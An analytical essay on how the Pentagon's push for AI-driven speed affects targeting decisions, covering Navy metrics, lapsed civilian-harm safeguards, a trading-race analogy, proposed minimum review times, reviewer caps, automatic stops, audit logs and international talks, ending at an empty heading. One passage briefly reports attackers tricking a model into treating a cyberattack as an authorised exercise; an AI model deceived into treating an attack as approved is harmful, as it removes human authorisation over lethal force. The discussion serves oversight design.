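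In July 2026 the Navy adopted a metric for the same priorities. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a five-step "Bits2Effects Cycle" that runs from collecting data to using it in operations. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, the main performance metric is *Mean Time to Effect*, which The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes as the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response or adaptation. The strategy also repeats Hegseth's judgement about imperfect alignment.

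The Navy has a good reason to want some acceleration. In DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy to ‘out-learn and out-fight’*, the acting secretary, Hung Cao, points out that naval forces defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies this year. If Iran changes how its drones fly, a ship needs updated software before the next attack. Few critics of fast targeting would want that update to take longer.

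But the measure combines adoption speed with combat tempo, and an average may not show which of them improved. Suppose that in one month the Navy completes nine software updates, each taking 240 hours, and one strike, taking 10 hours. The mean is 217 hours. Halving the time for the strike lowers the mean to 216.5 hours, while halving the time for the updates lowers it to 109. A commander who wanted to lower the mean would therefore work on the updates rather than the strike.

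But if the Navy measures strikes separately, the same commander can halve his number by cutting five hours from the strike, and some of those hours may be time spent on review. MeriTalk reports that a new team will choose the priority cycles and report on their performance starting between October and December 2026. The effect on strike decisions will depend a lot on which cycles the team chooses.

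The measure also does not account for the value of catching a mistake. A strike on a school would count like any other, but if an officer finds that the building is a school and cancels the strike, the case may never enter the average because there is no military effect to time.

Some Navy officials already describe human review as a delay. Stuart Wagner, who worked on the strategy, told Breaking Defense (2025) that learning from data won't work in real time "if we have humans that are reading security classification guides". He meant the rules for sharing data, which a machine may well be able to apply. Extending the same reasoning to the lawyer who checks a target would be more dangerous.

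The strategy also makes it harder to say who is responsible for the pace. The U.S. Navy says it will push decisions about risk "to the lowest level". If Hegseth demands speed and a lieutenant signs the form accepting the risk, the lieutenant looks responsible for a choice that Hegseth had largely made.

### Orders that did not produce speed

Technology alone doesn't force armies to accelerate, or Hegseth wouldn't have needed deadlines, a board and monthly reports. GovCIO Media & Research quotes Stanley saying that the department's acquisition system is designed to build aircraft carriers in ten years, "not AI systems in six months". In March, the Navy launched a contest for staff to show how much time AI saves them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*.

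This counts against strong inevitability but not against conditional inevitability. Mobilisation after an invasion also requires a government order, but that order doesn't show that the government had an acceptable alternative.

The results have been mixed. In his January speech, Hegseth promised that the AI model Grok would join GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, "later this month" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The Pentagon announced Grok's arrival on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, an authority to operate, the security approval that software needs to run on military networks, could still take up to 18 months. Officials were reviewing that process to speed it up, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

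Contracting and AI adoption did get faster. Stanley told Congress that the department could award some contracts in as little as 45 days instead of years. He later said that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil and up to 2 million a week used it by September. But the portal mostly shows how quickly the department adopted AI, and it is little evidence of how quickly anyone approves a strike.

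The pace-setting projects are harder to judge. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations and still hadn't published the projects' status by mid-August. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, claims on its website that one of the projects, Swarm Forge, took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. Both accounts could be right if Swarm Forge succeeded and other projects fell behind.

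The administration itself caused some of the delay. DefenseScoop reported that the AI office had lost many senior and technical staff during Trump's cuts to the federal workforce, and that Emil Michael, who oversees it, had to "rebuild talent" before the new projects could succeed. More generally, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

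Hegseth chose to pursue speed, but he couldn't choose how much he got. This weakens the idea that leaders can set the pace as they like. It also means that slowness isn't always deliberate. Perhaps nobody decided that checking a program's security should take 18 months, and some of those months may add no safety.

### Safeguards that lapsed without an announcement

Officials can also speed up war by removing the people who would have slowed a bad strike. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. One action was to use red teams, independent groups that look for mistakes in a military plan, including misidentified targets.

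The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven of its eleven civilian-harm objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, it had fully met none. Offices had stopped paying for a shared database of civilian-harm incidents, which was due on 1 October, and had lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The Army had also stopped funding red-team instructors. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow.

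Others state the finding more strongly than the inspector general does. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* treats it as proof that the Pentagon is breaking the law. At a House hearing described in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, the Democrat Adam Smith told the Army's leaders, "You are in violation of the law right now". Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that the cuts had left the department unable to comply, according to The Intercept (2026).

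The acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army proposed the cuts in February 2025, eleven months before the January memorandum, so the memorandum should not be blamed for this failure. Part of the failure began even earlier. Offices had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't say which office was responsible for each action until December 2024.

The case supports the claim that a more careful course would have been manageable. The Intercept reported that the main civilian-protection centre had 40 civilian staff before the cuts, in a department of about three million people. The wider programme employed more, but it was tiny compared with the forces it advised. Officials from the Joint Staff and regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts were a military risk too, since hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and can damage alliances.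 It is hard to see how rivalry with China required the Pentagon to lose these people.

It is less clear who made the decision. As of April 2026, Hegseth hadn't announced whether he accepted the proposals. One command had already given up most of its specialists and their work by March 2025, and an official at another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. Both could say they were only waiting for an answer. The choice argument has to account for cases like this, where leaders leave a question open and their subordinates settle it by guessing what they want. The officials who proposed the cuts and the Army leaders who stopped the funding can at least explain why they acted before the secretary had decided.

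### Choosing under threat

A defender of speed could accept all this and reply that a choice made under threat is not a real choice. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint does so deliberately, but nobody blames him. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that in September 2026 Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

Aristotle discussed a similar case, in which a ship's captain throws cargo overboard to survive a storm. Nobody would do this in calm weather, but a sensible captain would in a storm, and Aristotle thought the act was closer to voluntary than to forced. The cargo's owners can accept that the storm was real and still ask whether the captain had to throw out so much.

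The same question applies to the Pentagon. An incoming missile explains why a crew can't wait for a lawyer, but not why a new chatbot must reach office workers within 30 days, or why Central Command had only one person left to look for civilians before the Minab strike. Stanley was also speaking about AI development in general. A country can keep its best models and spend an hour reviewing each planned strike on a building without disarming.

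Stanley also said that American technology companies are ahead and will stay ahead. If so, some delay is less dangerous for the United States than for a country that is trying to catch up. He could answer that the United States will lose its lead if it relaxes, but then he should be able to say roughly how much delay would endanger that lead, since two months of testing would put it at less risk than two years.

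A related fear is that dictatorships will move faster because nobody can stop them. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, calls the choice between speed and democracy "a false binary" in her essay *The 30-Day problem*. She argues that authoritarian governments deploy AI quickly but also fail badly, because people can't challenge the mistakes. Her examples are civilian, such as Chinese Covid apps that wrongly kept people in lockdown, so they show only that the danger exists.

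### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Officials may have had a choice once and lost it later. If a headquarters retires the separate computer systems that Maven replaced, and the people who ran them leave, it can't easily return to the old way of working. Germany's generals had similarly let their plan for the west become the only one they were ready to carry out by 1914.

Armies do reverse large decisions, but slowly. In the 1950s, according to *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025), the US Army reorganised itself around tactical nuclear weapons. It replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" units of five battle groups each, but found that the groups were too small for prolonged fighting. The experiment took nearly a decade. In the 2000s the Army planned a force built around automated vehicles and networks, called Future Combat Systems, and cancelled it after spending tens of billions of dollars,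 by Plummer's estimate.

Plummer uses these examples to argue that the Pentagon shouldn't reorganise itself around AI yet. He published his article less than three weeks before Hegseth's memorandum, so a slower course was already under public discussion. Plummer, a former Army officer, admits that the Pentagon's "slow and steady" approach may come mainly from bureaucratic inertia, but he thinks it protects the department from its own enthusiasm. His doubts about AI on the battlefield look weaker since the Iran campaign, where staff relied on Maven every day, but the campaign doesn't settle whether the Pentagon should depend on it.

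If early choices rule out later ones, there is more reason to make the early ones carefully, and some of the responsibility shifts from the officers who now run the system to the officials who designed it.

The objection applies less to changing the tempo than to changing the technology. A headquarters that can no longer work without Maven can still use it to prepare 200 targets a day instead of 1,000. The greater obstacle may be that leaders have come to expect 1,000. That expectation is also hard to change, but a president can change it with one order, and can't replace a missing workforce that way.

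### When delay costs lives

Waiting can also kill people. In February 2005 US Marines in western Iraq asked for nearly 1,200 mine-resistant vehicles to protect them from roadside bombs, but the request stalled. In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made these vehicles the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority, and thousands reached the troops over the following year. Researchers disagree about how many lives the vehicles saved, but the two-year delay is hard to defend.

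This is consistent with the argument that speed is a political choice, because going slowly is also a choice. The officials who let the request sit were accountable for the delay, just as Hegseth is accountable for what he speeds up. Gates also sped up one purchase without reducing the time officers had for deciding whether to approve strikes.

AI can likewise save time without removing a safeguard. The Decoder mentions a Navy program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If the plan is as good as before, the staff have saved most of a month's work. Marwala, who favours "deliberate friction", accepts that even a three-second delay can be critical against a hypersonic missile.

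Testing a new model is a harder case. Suppose that it would save $g$ more lives a day than the model already in service, that testing takes $d$ extra days, and that testing has a probability $q$ of finding a fault that would otherwise kill $H$ people. Testing saves more lives than it costs when

$$qH > gd$$

If the new model saves one extra life every 20 days, then $g = 0.05$, and during 60 days of testing 3 people die whom the model would have saved. With a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, testing is worthwhile if the fault would kill more than 30 people. The strike on the school in Minab killed several times that many, so a mistake of that size is possible, whatever caused that strike.

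Testing delays only the new model's improvement over the old one, $g$, because the old model stays in service during the tests. In peacetime $g$ is close to zero, so the delay leads to few deaths unless a war starts before testing ends. In the middle of a war $g$ may be large. A rule that treats every month as wartime therefore gives up testing when the delay would do the least harm. Skipping the tests may not even deliver the new model's benefit, since Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust, and then bypass, a model whose faults nobody has mapped.

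### A race that no trader can leave

The most difficult objection to the argument that acceleration is a choice is that rivals might be able to slow down together even though none of them can do it alone. Stock trading is a close comparison because traders compete over milliseconds, and economists have traced that race to a specific rule. The best-known account is *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013).

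A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York follow the same index of American shares. When the price in Chicago jumps, every fast trader knows that the price in New York is about to rise too. Suppose one firm has an offer in New York to sell at $100, and the fund is now worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other traders try to buy at the old price.

Most exchanges trade continuously, processing messages one at a time in order of arrival. Suppose ten firms are equally fast, and one of them has an offer to sell at a price set before some news came out. When the news arrives, that firm tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy, and one of the buyers gets there first nine times out of ten. The seller usually loses money even though it learned the news at the same moment as everyone else. To protect itself from such losses, it offers worse prices to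 ordinary investors.

Each trading firm can gain by becoming a little faster, whatever the others do. In 2010 a company opened a new cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round-trip time from about 16 milliseconds to 13. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) puts the cost at $300 million. Once every serious firm has paid for the faster line, none is ahead, and all would have been better off if none had paid for it.

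Competition among traders didn't reduce the reward for speed either. Budish and colleagues found that the typical trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each one stayed about the same.

In the published version of 2015, Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe the race as "a symptom of flawed market design". They propose *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is faster by $\delta$ gains from it only if the news arrives in the last $\delta$ of an interval of length $\tau$, which happens in a fraction

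$$\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

of cases. With an advantage of 1 millisecond and an interval of 100, that is 1 percent. If the news arrives earlier, the seller has time to cancel. If it doesn't, several buyers bid for its offer in the same auction and push the price up to about $100.05, which leaves no profit in being first. They also told the American futures regulator that batching would probably make small flash crashes less likely.

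The computers would be as fast as before, but firms would have almost no reason to race for milliseconds. This is good evidence against strong inevitability, because the rule creates the race and a different rule would end it. It is also good evidence for the objection, because a firm that decided on its own to wait a tenth of a second would lose money until it stopped waiting or went bankrupt.

A regulator could impose the new rule on every trader at once, but rival states have no such regulator, and no neutral exchange receives their attacks and processes them together. Being slow can also do far more harm in war, where a state may lose its fleet, than in trading, where the usual loss is a few cents on a trade. Speed in war can also be useful in itself, for example to the crew of a ship under attack, whereas a price that moves three milliseconds sooner helps nobody outside the trading firms.

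Having a regulator isn't enough. American regulators haven't required batch auctions, and exchanges have little reason to want them because they profit from selling fast connections. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders at intervals of several seconds until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

The comparison still holds in that a race depends on the conditions under which rivals compete. States have sometimes changed those conditions without a regulator, for example by hiding missiles in submarines or banning the fastest missiles by treaty. An official who can't withdraw from the race unilaterally can still be held responsible for whether he tried to change its conditions. The United States, for instance, could have endorsed the non-binding principles on military AI in February 2026 but did not.

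The comparison fits much better inside the Pentagon. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells the AI office to rank projects by speed and impact, and to fund them mainly according to measured usage and mission impact. A project leader who wants two more months of testing may fear that another team will finish first and take the funds. Like the trader, he can't safely slow down alone. But the competing teams all work for the same department, and the secretary who wrote the rules can change them without China's agreement.

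## Ways to govern tempo, and what each view makes of them

Mohammed, who thinks speed is the central problem, recommends *deliberate delay*, a pause or extra review built into a process to protect judgment. In Oxford Political Review she suggests mandatory human review when a conflict is about to escalate, structured delays for especially risky decisions, and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. She gives no numbers and doesn't say who would enforce these measures. Those details matter because a rule can lengthen every decision without reducing the number of strikes.

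### The five-second minimum

The most precise proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group. In its *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik asks Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, ships, aircraft and vehicles when nothing forces an immediate decision.

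It would exclude systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as a tank's active protection system or a gun that intercepts mortar shells. Commanders could waive the five seconds when an operation required it, or demand longer, for instance where many civilians live nearby.

Compliance would be easy to check, since software could lock the firing command for five seconds and record the time. The waiver is a weaker point, because a commander in a hurry would decide whether the delay applies, and Viteznik proposes no limit on waivers and no later review of them.

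She arrives at five seconds from two kinds of research, one suggesting a lower limit and the other an upper limit. Drivers who take over from an automated car understand almost nothing of the traffic in under three seconds, she writes, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Soldiers became worse at telling friend from enemy when position updates were delayed by roughly ten seconds.

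ARI doesn't name its driving studies, but the figures resemble those in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). The researchers showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and said how fast each was going relative to their own. In an earlier pilot, seven people pressed a key once they felt ready to take control.

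Other researchers used driving simulators. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) handed control back to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. Eriksson and Stanton watched 26 people take over at 70 miles an hour when nothing was urgent, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). EE World reports the range of takeover times Eriksson and Stanton measured.

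| Task | Time people needed |
|---|---|
| Say where the other cars are | Answers improved up to 7–12 seconds |
| Spot a hidden hazard as well as someone already driving | At least 8 seconds |
| Feel ready to take control | Usually 12 seconds, at the least 3 |
| Judge how fast the other cars are going | 20 seconds or more |
| Take control in calm conditions | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |

Five seconds of warning is clearly better than two. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got safely past a hazard, while drivers with five or eight did considerably better. But five seconds is less than people needed for most of the tasks in the table. In a Dutch simulator, drivers with four seconds' warning looked at 29 percent of the hidden hazards, and those with six seconds looked at only 47 percent.

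Viteznik describes awareness as three stages: noticing what is there, understanding it, and predicting what it will do next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies these stages to the driving studies and concludes that noticing is quick, while understanding what others are doing takes longer. If that is right, an officer with five seconds could see a boat approaching but might not be able to tell whether it was attacking.

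Drivers also have an easier job in one respect, because they look at the road itself. A targeting officer often looks at a label assigned by software and has to check whether it is right. Reading X-rays may be a closer comparison. Lu and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists who saw each image for a quarter of a second found 70 percent of obvious cancers, compared with 98 percent when they had unlimited time. Extra time helped more with subtle cancers, raising the detection rate from 30 to 74 percent.

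The ten-second ceiling is based on a result about soldiers whose screens show positions ten seconds late. An officer who thinks for ten seconds while her screen keeps updating still sees current information, so the result is little reason to keep the minimum short.

Viteznik's main military example is the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, although she says the operator had less than ten seconds rather than about a minute. She admits that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft. The rule also exempts incoming missiles, and that exemption depends on the computer identifying them correctly. The computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the rule probably wouldn't have applied.

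### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Officers who described Israel's Lavender system said staff spent about 20 seconds on each name, four times the five seconds ARI would require. If their account is accurate, the army could have followed ARI's rule without changing anything. A single officer making all thousand targeting decisions of the first day in Iran, one after another, could also have followed it, since War on the Rocks's figure allows 86 seconds for each.

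At five seconds a name, one reviewer could approve 720 names an hour and finish Lavender's reported list of 37,000 in 51 hours. More generally, if $R$ reviewers must each give every case $f$ seconds of attention, then

$$\text{approvals per hour} \le \frac{3{,}600 \times R}{f}$$

A headquarters can always raise this limit by adding reviewers. Ten of them, at five seconds each, could approve 7,200 targets an hour.

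Even that assumes the reviewers take cases one at a time. ARI's rule, as worded, measures the time between the recommendation and the attack. Suppose software recommends 100 targets at nine o'clock. Five seconds later, all 100 meet the minimum wait, and an officer can approve the whole list with one button. A one-hour minimum would leave the same gap, since all 100 could be approved together at ten o'clock.

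The rule works better against the danger Viteznik describes at the start of her article, in which a naval officer gets a recommendation with the authorisation already attached and has no time to question it. Five seconds would at least let the officer say no. To protect judgment in a campaign with thousands of targets, a minimum would have to require minutes of the reviewer's attention for each case.

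### Limits on each reviewer's workload

American law already limits how fast some people may work. In the 1980s journalists reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers in Pap smears, and that some laboratories paid them by the slide. Congress passed a law in 1988, and federal rules now let one person examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. At that limit, each slide gets an average of 4.8 minutes. The laboratory must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that staff judged normal.

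A defence ministry could write a similar rule for targets. If each reviewer could approve at most 10 targets in an eight-hour shift, an average of 48 minutes each, 60 reviewers could approve 600 a day. A headquarters that wanted 1,000 would need 100 reviewers. The cap would still allow a large campaign, but leaders would have to provide enough reviewers before ordering one. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the number of approvals with the duty roster.

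A cap guarantees only an average review time per target, though. A reviewer could spend one minute on each of nine targets and the rest of the shift on the tenth. A headquarters could also put a list of 40 buildings on one form and count it as one approval, or hand the job to clerks who have never assessed a target. So the rule would have to define what counts as a case and who is qualified to review it. It would also need a reserve of reviewers, because a mobile launcher may appear just after everyone on duty has reached the limit.

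### Longer review for riskier targets

Reviewers should spend more time on a building next to a school than on an isolated radar. Mohammed's structured delays would apply only to high-risk decisions. Burak Oktenli, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, would also make the human's role depend on the possible harm. A machine might move a sensor by itself, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian buildings.

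In *AI on the Frontline* (2025), Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, suggests sorting cases by the software's confidence instead. High confidence could authorise immediate action, medium confidence could require human review, and low confidence would mean collecting more information. She is trying to solve a different problem, which is that NATO members use different confidence thresholds, so two allied units may get the same recommendation and one will fire while the other waits. Common thresholds would fix that, and commanders could check by giving several units the same inputs in an exercise and comparing what they do.

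The stakes are a better guide than the software's confidence to how long people should deliberate. Suppose the software assigns 80 percent confidence to a radar on an empty hill and 97 percent to a block of flats. Under Kreps's bands, a person might review the radar but not the flats. But the flats need the closer review, because greater possible harm calls for greater certainty, as in the earlier example of the lorry next to a school.

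One weakness of a rule based on stakes is that somebody has to know the stakes in advance. The intelligence database still listed the school in Minab as a military site, so software using it might have sent the school for the shortest review. A safer rule would treat every building as high-risk until a person had checked a recent picture of it. That would be slow for a commander with hundreds of buildings on the list, although most could be checked before a war.

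### Teams that challenge recommendations

A second reviewer helps most when she knows something the first doesn't. Suppose a list contains 40 wrong targets and the first reviewers catch 20. If an independent team catches half of the rest, 10 get through. But if the team reads the same outdated database and makes the same mistakes, all 20 get through, and everyone feels safer because two groups have checked the list.

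The team therefore needs its own sources, the authority to hold back a target, and a budget that the officers it criticises can't cut. Central Command's civilian-harm team had lost nearly all its staff before the Minab strike, and nobody had to consult it. Congress could require such a team to sign off on certain kinds of target, and inspectors could then look for strikes without a signature.

The War on the Rocks essay would give part of this work to an AI that tests every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Unlike a small human team, it could keep up with 1,000 recommendations a day. It could also remind a commander of earlier cases or of an ally's objections. But the essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The AI may also share blind spots with the system it checks if both were trained on similar data, so the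 human team would still have to test the checking AI.

### Automatic stops

Oktenli wants machines to pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. Suppose software proposes 600 strikes in an hour and an officer has time to examine 30. If strikes go ahead unless she objects, the other 570 happen without review, whereas under Oktenli's rule they would be aborted. The rule can therefore limit the pace of strikes to what people can review, provided they don't approve everything just to keep up.

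He would put the check outside the AI model, ideally in separate hardware. In November 2025 an AI company disclosed a cyberattack on about 30 organisations in which the attackers had tricked a model into treating the operation as an authorised exercise. Someone could similarly trick a model into treating an attack as approved by a commander. The Pentagon could require a separate check in its contracts, and testers could withhold authorisation on a test range and see whether the weapon stops.

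Aborting is the wrong default when doing nothing is more dangerous, as for a ship with a missile 30 seconds away. An enemy could also jam the link so that every strike lapses. This would delay a strike on a warehouse by a day, but a drone chasing a launcher may lose its target. Oktenli himself opposes slowing autonomous systems to human speed in general, because he expects an adversary won't do the same. He wants commanders to be confident enough in the system's limits to use it quickly.

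### Measuring how well people decide

A force that reports only its speed will have trouble noticing when its judgment gets worse. Kreps proposes attaching the time, the model's version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. The record could also easily include how long someone took to approve the recommendation.

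An average review time could hide many hurried decisions, so an inspector should also ask for the median and for separate figures for targets near homes and schools.

The time people spend on a review doesn't measure its quality, though, and neither does the share of recommendations they reject. A 1 percent rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the recommendations. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners find. A military could plant false targets in training files that aren't connected to any weapon. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, their true detection rate would probably lie between 46 and 74 percent, which is imprecise but much better than a guess.

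Staff may be more careful if they suspect a test, so the real rate could be lower. Secrecy is another difficulty, since outsiders won't see the files. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearances could review them if someone there had the time.

### American law in December 2026

American law doesn't set a minimum time for approving a strike, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate" human judgment. According to Oktenli, the defence act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to create senior oversight of advanced AI.

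The bill for 2027 could go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and require that operators can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military would have to keep records of how systems select targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out a separate proposal to ban its use in choosing nuclear targets.

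None of the provisions that the Arms Control Association describes sets a time limit. The records and incident reports could still show whether haste causes mistakes, and an operator can intervene only if she has time to. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

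The House passed its version in July by 216 to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In early December the two chambers were still negotiating the final text, and Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that leaders were considering combining it with a funding bill. Negotiators could still drop the Senate committee's AI rules.

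They could also return next year. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Reed and Chris Coons wrote the bill from which the committee took most of its AI text. The Pentagon isn't waiting for either outcome. It plans to create a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer by October 2027, according to a memo of 3 December reported in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

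### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks concern weapons that select their own targets. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that on 4 September a group of government experts reached consensus on elements for a possible agreement but did not decide its legal form.

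The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with these elements. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement". She also recalled that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

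Decisions under this convention need every member's agreement. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. In October, 163 states, a large majority, had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it wouldn't bind the countries that are fielding much of the technology.

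Even if the Geneva talks produced a ban on autonomous weapons, it would do little to slow military decisions. The ban probably wouldn't cover Lavender or the Gospel, and an army could comply by having a person approve each attack on a screen, which would add only the time it takes to press a button.

### Declarations on military AI

Other processes cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have produced voluntary principles, but the United States and China declined to endorse those of February 2026. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, and a later resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. A government could bring up the speed of targeting in either forum, but neither can impose a limit on it.

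The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has come closest to asking for one. In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, it argued that people may need to make decisions about using force at human speed, not machine speed. This usefully covers people who use software as well as weapons that act alone. But "human speed" could mean an hour spent reviewing a file or the 20 seconds that officers reported from Gaza, so a state could endorse the phrase without changing its procedures.

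The ICRC's recent appeals have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In October, it called on states to set rules for these weapons in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). During the November conference, it urged states to preserve meaningful human control over force in a statement titled *Autonomous weapons* (2026). After the conference, it asked for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly.

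Voluntary principles can still be useful if they make governments say what they do. Mohammed wants rival states to explain their doctrine to each other and give assurances that people keep authority over force. She argues that nuclear rivals became safer by reducing uncertainty about each other's intentions, without revealing everything. Such assurances need to be specific to add much. If a government publishes a rule that an officer of a named rank must approve certain strikes, outsiders can ask whether the rule was followed when a strike goes wrong.

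### Crisis channels and rules at sea

On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for incidents involving AI, along with a wider dialogue, as Axios reported. Such a channel could let one side explain that a drone had malfunctioned before the other retaliated. It works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{message}} + t_{\text{answer}} < t_{\text{retaliation}}$$

Suppose a patrol boat fires by mistake, and its officers need 5 minutes to realise it, 10 to send a message to the other side and 15 to get a reply. That takes half an hour in total, which is too long if the other side's boats fire back within a minute. The two governments could add a rule that automated forces hold fire for half an hour after a first incident, except to shoot down incoming weapons. Each would then have to trust the other's boats to hold fire too.

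The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of this kind in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships. Under their agreement on incidents at sea, captains had to keep clear of each other and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review violations. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles.

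Separation rules like these can give commanders more time without changing anyone's software. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in about 33 seconds and 100 kilometres in about five and a half minutes. If both fleets keep their unmanned boats 100 kilometres apart instead of 10, each commander has five more minutes to question a warning. A government may refuse such a rule because it wants to patrol the waters in between.

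### Whether anyone can verify speed

Both sides can check that distance by radar or satellite, whereas neither can see how long an officer spends on a file. An enemy can sometimes learn something from the attacks themselves. If a launcher leaves its tunnel at 10:00 and a missile that flew for six minutes hits it at 10:09, everything before the launch took at most three minutes:

$$t_{\text{review}} \le t_{\text{hit}} - t_{\text{appearance}} - t_{\text{flight}}$$

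This approach can prove that a review was short but not that it was long, because the file may have sat unread in a queue. It also provides no evidence about fixed targets, which someone may have reviewed years earlier. The evidence is available only after the shooting has started.

Computer records could provide more. Each headquarters would log when every recommendation arrived, who opened it and when they approved it. At the end of each day it would give the other side a *hash*, a short code calculated from the log. Nobody can practically reconstruct the log from the code, but changing a single entry would change the code. After a disputed strike, an inspector whom both sides accept could read that day's log, recalculate the code and confirm that no one had edited the log since.

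This method wouldn't show that the log was complete, since a headquarters could approve its urgent strikes on a second system. An officer could also leave a file open without reading it. Most governments would refuse to show an inspector how they choose targets, especially during a war. Allies might accept the method sooner than enemies would, and they also have a reason to want it, since they share responsibility for strikes they help plan.

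States could also invite observers to exercises, as European countries have done with large troop movements. Observers could time how long staff take to approve mock targets, but the hosts might work more slowly that day than in a war.

Negotiators will probably do better with physical arrangements that make it impossible to act quickly. If a country stores its warheads 50 kilometres from its missiles, crews need hours to bring the two together, whatever its software can do. Inspectors can count the warheads in storage and check the missiles for warheads. No comparable arrangement exists for an ordinary strike on a building, because the same aircraft can carry out a carefully reviewed attack or a careless one.

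Verification can be slow and still be useful. In the repeated version of the two-state game, restraint could survive even if each side needed several rounds to discover cheating. Slow methods, such as opening old logs, may therefore be enough for routine targeting, but they are much too slow where one surprise could decide a war.

### What each view recommends

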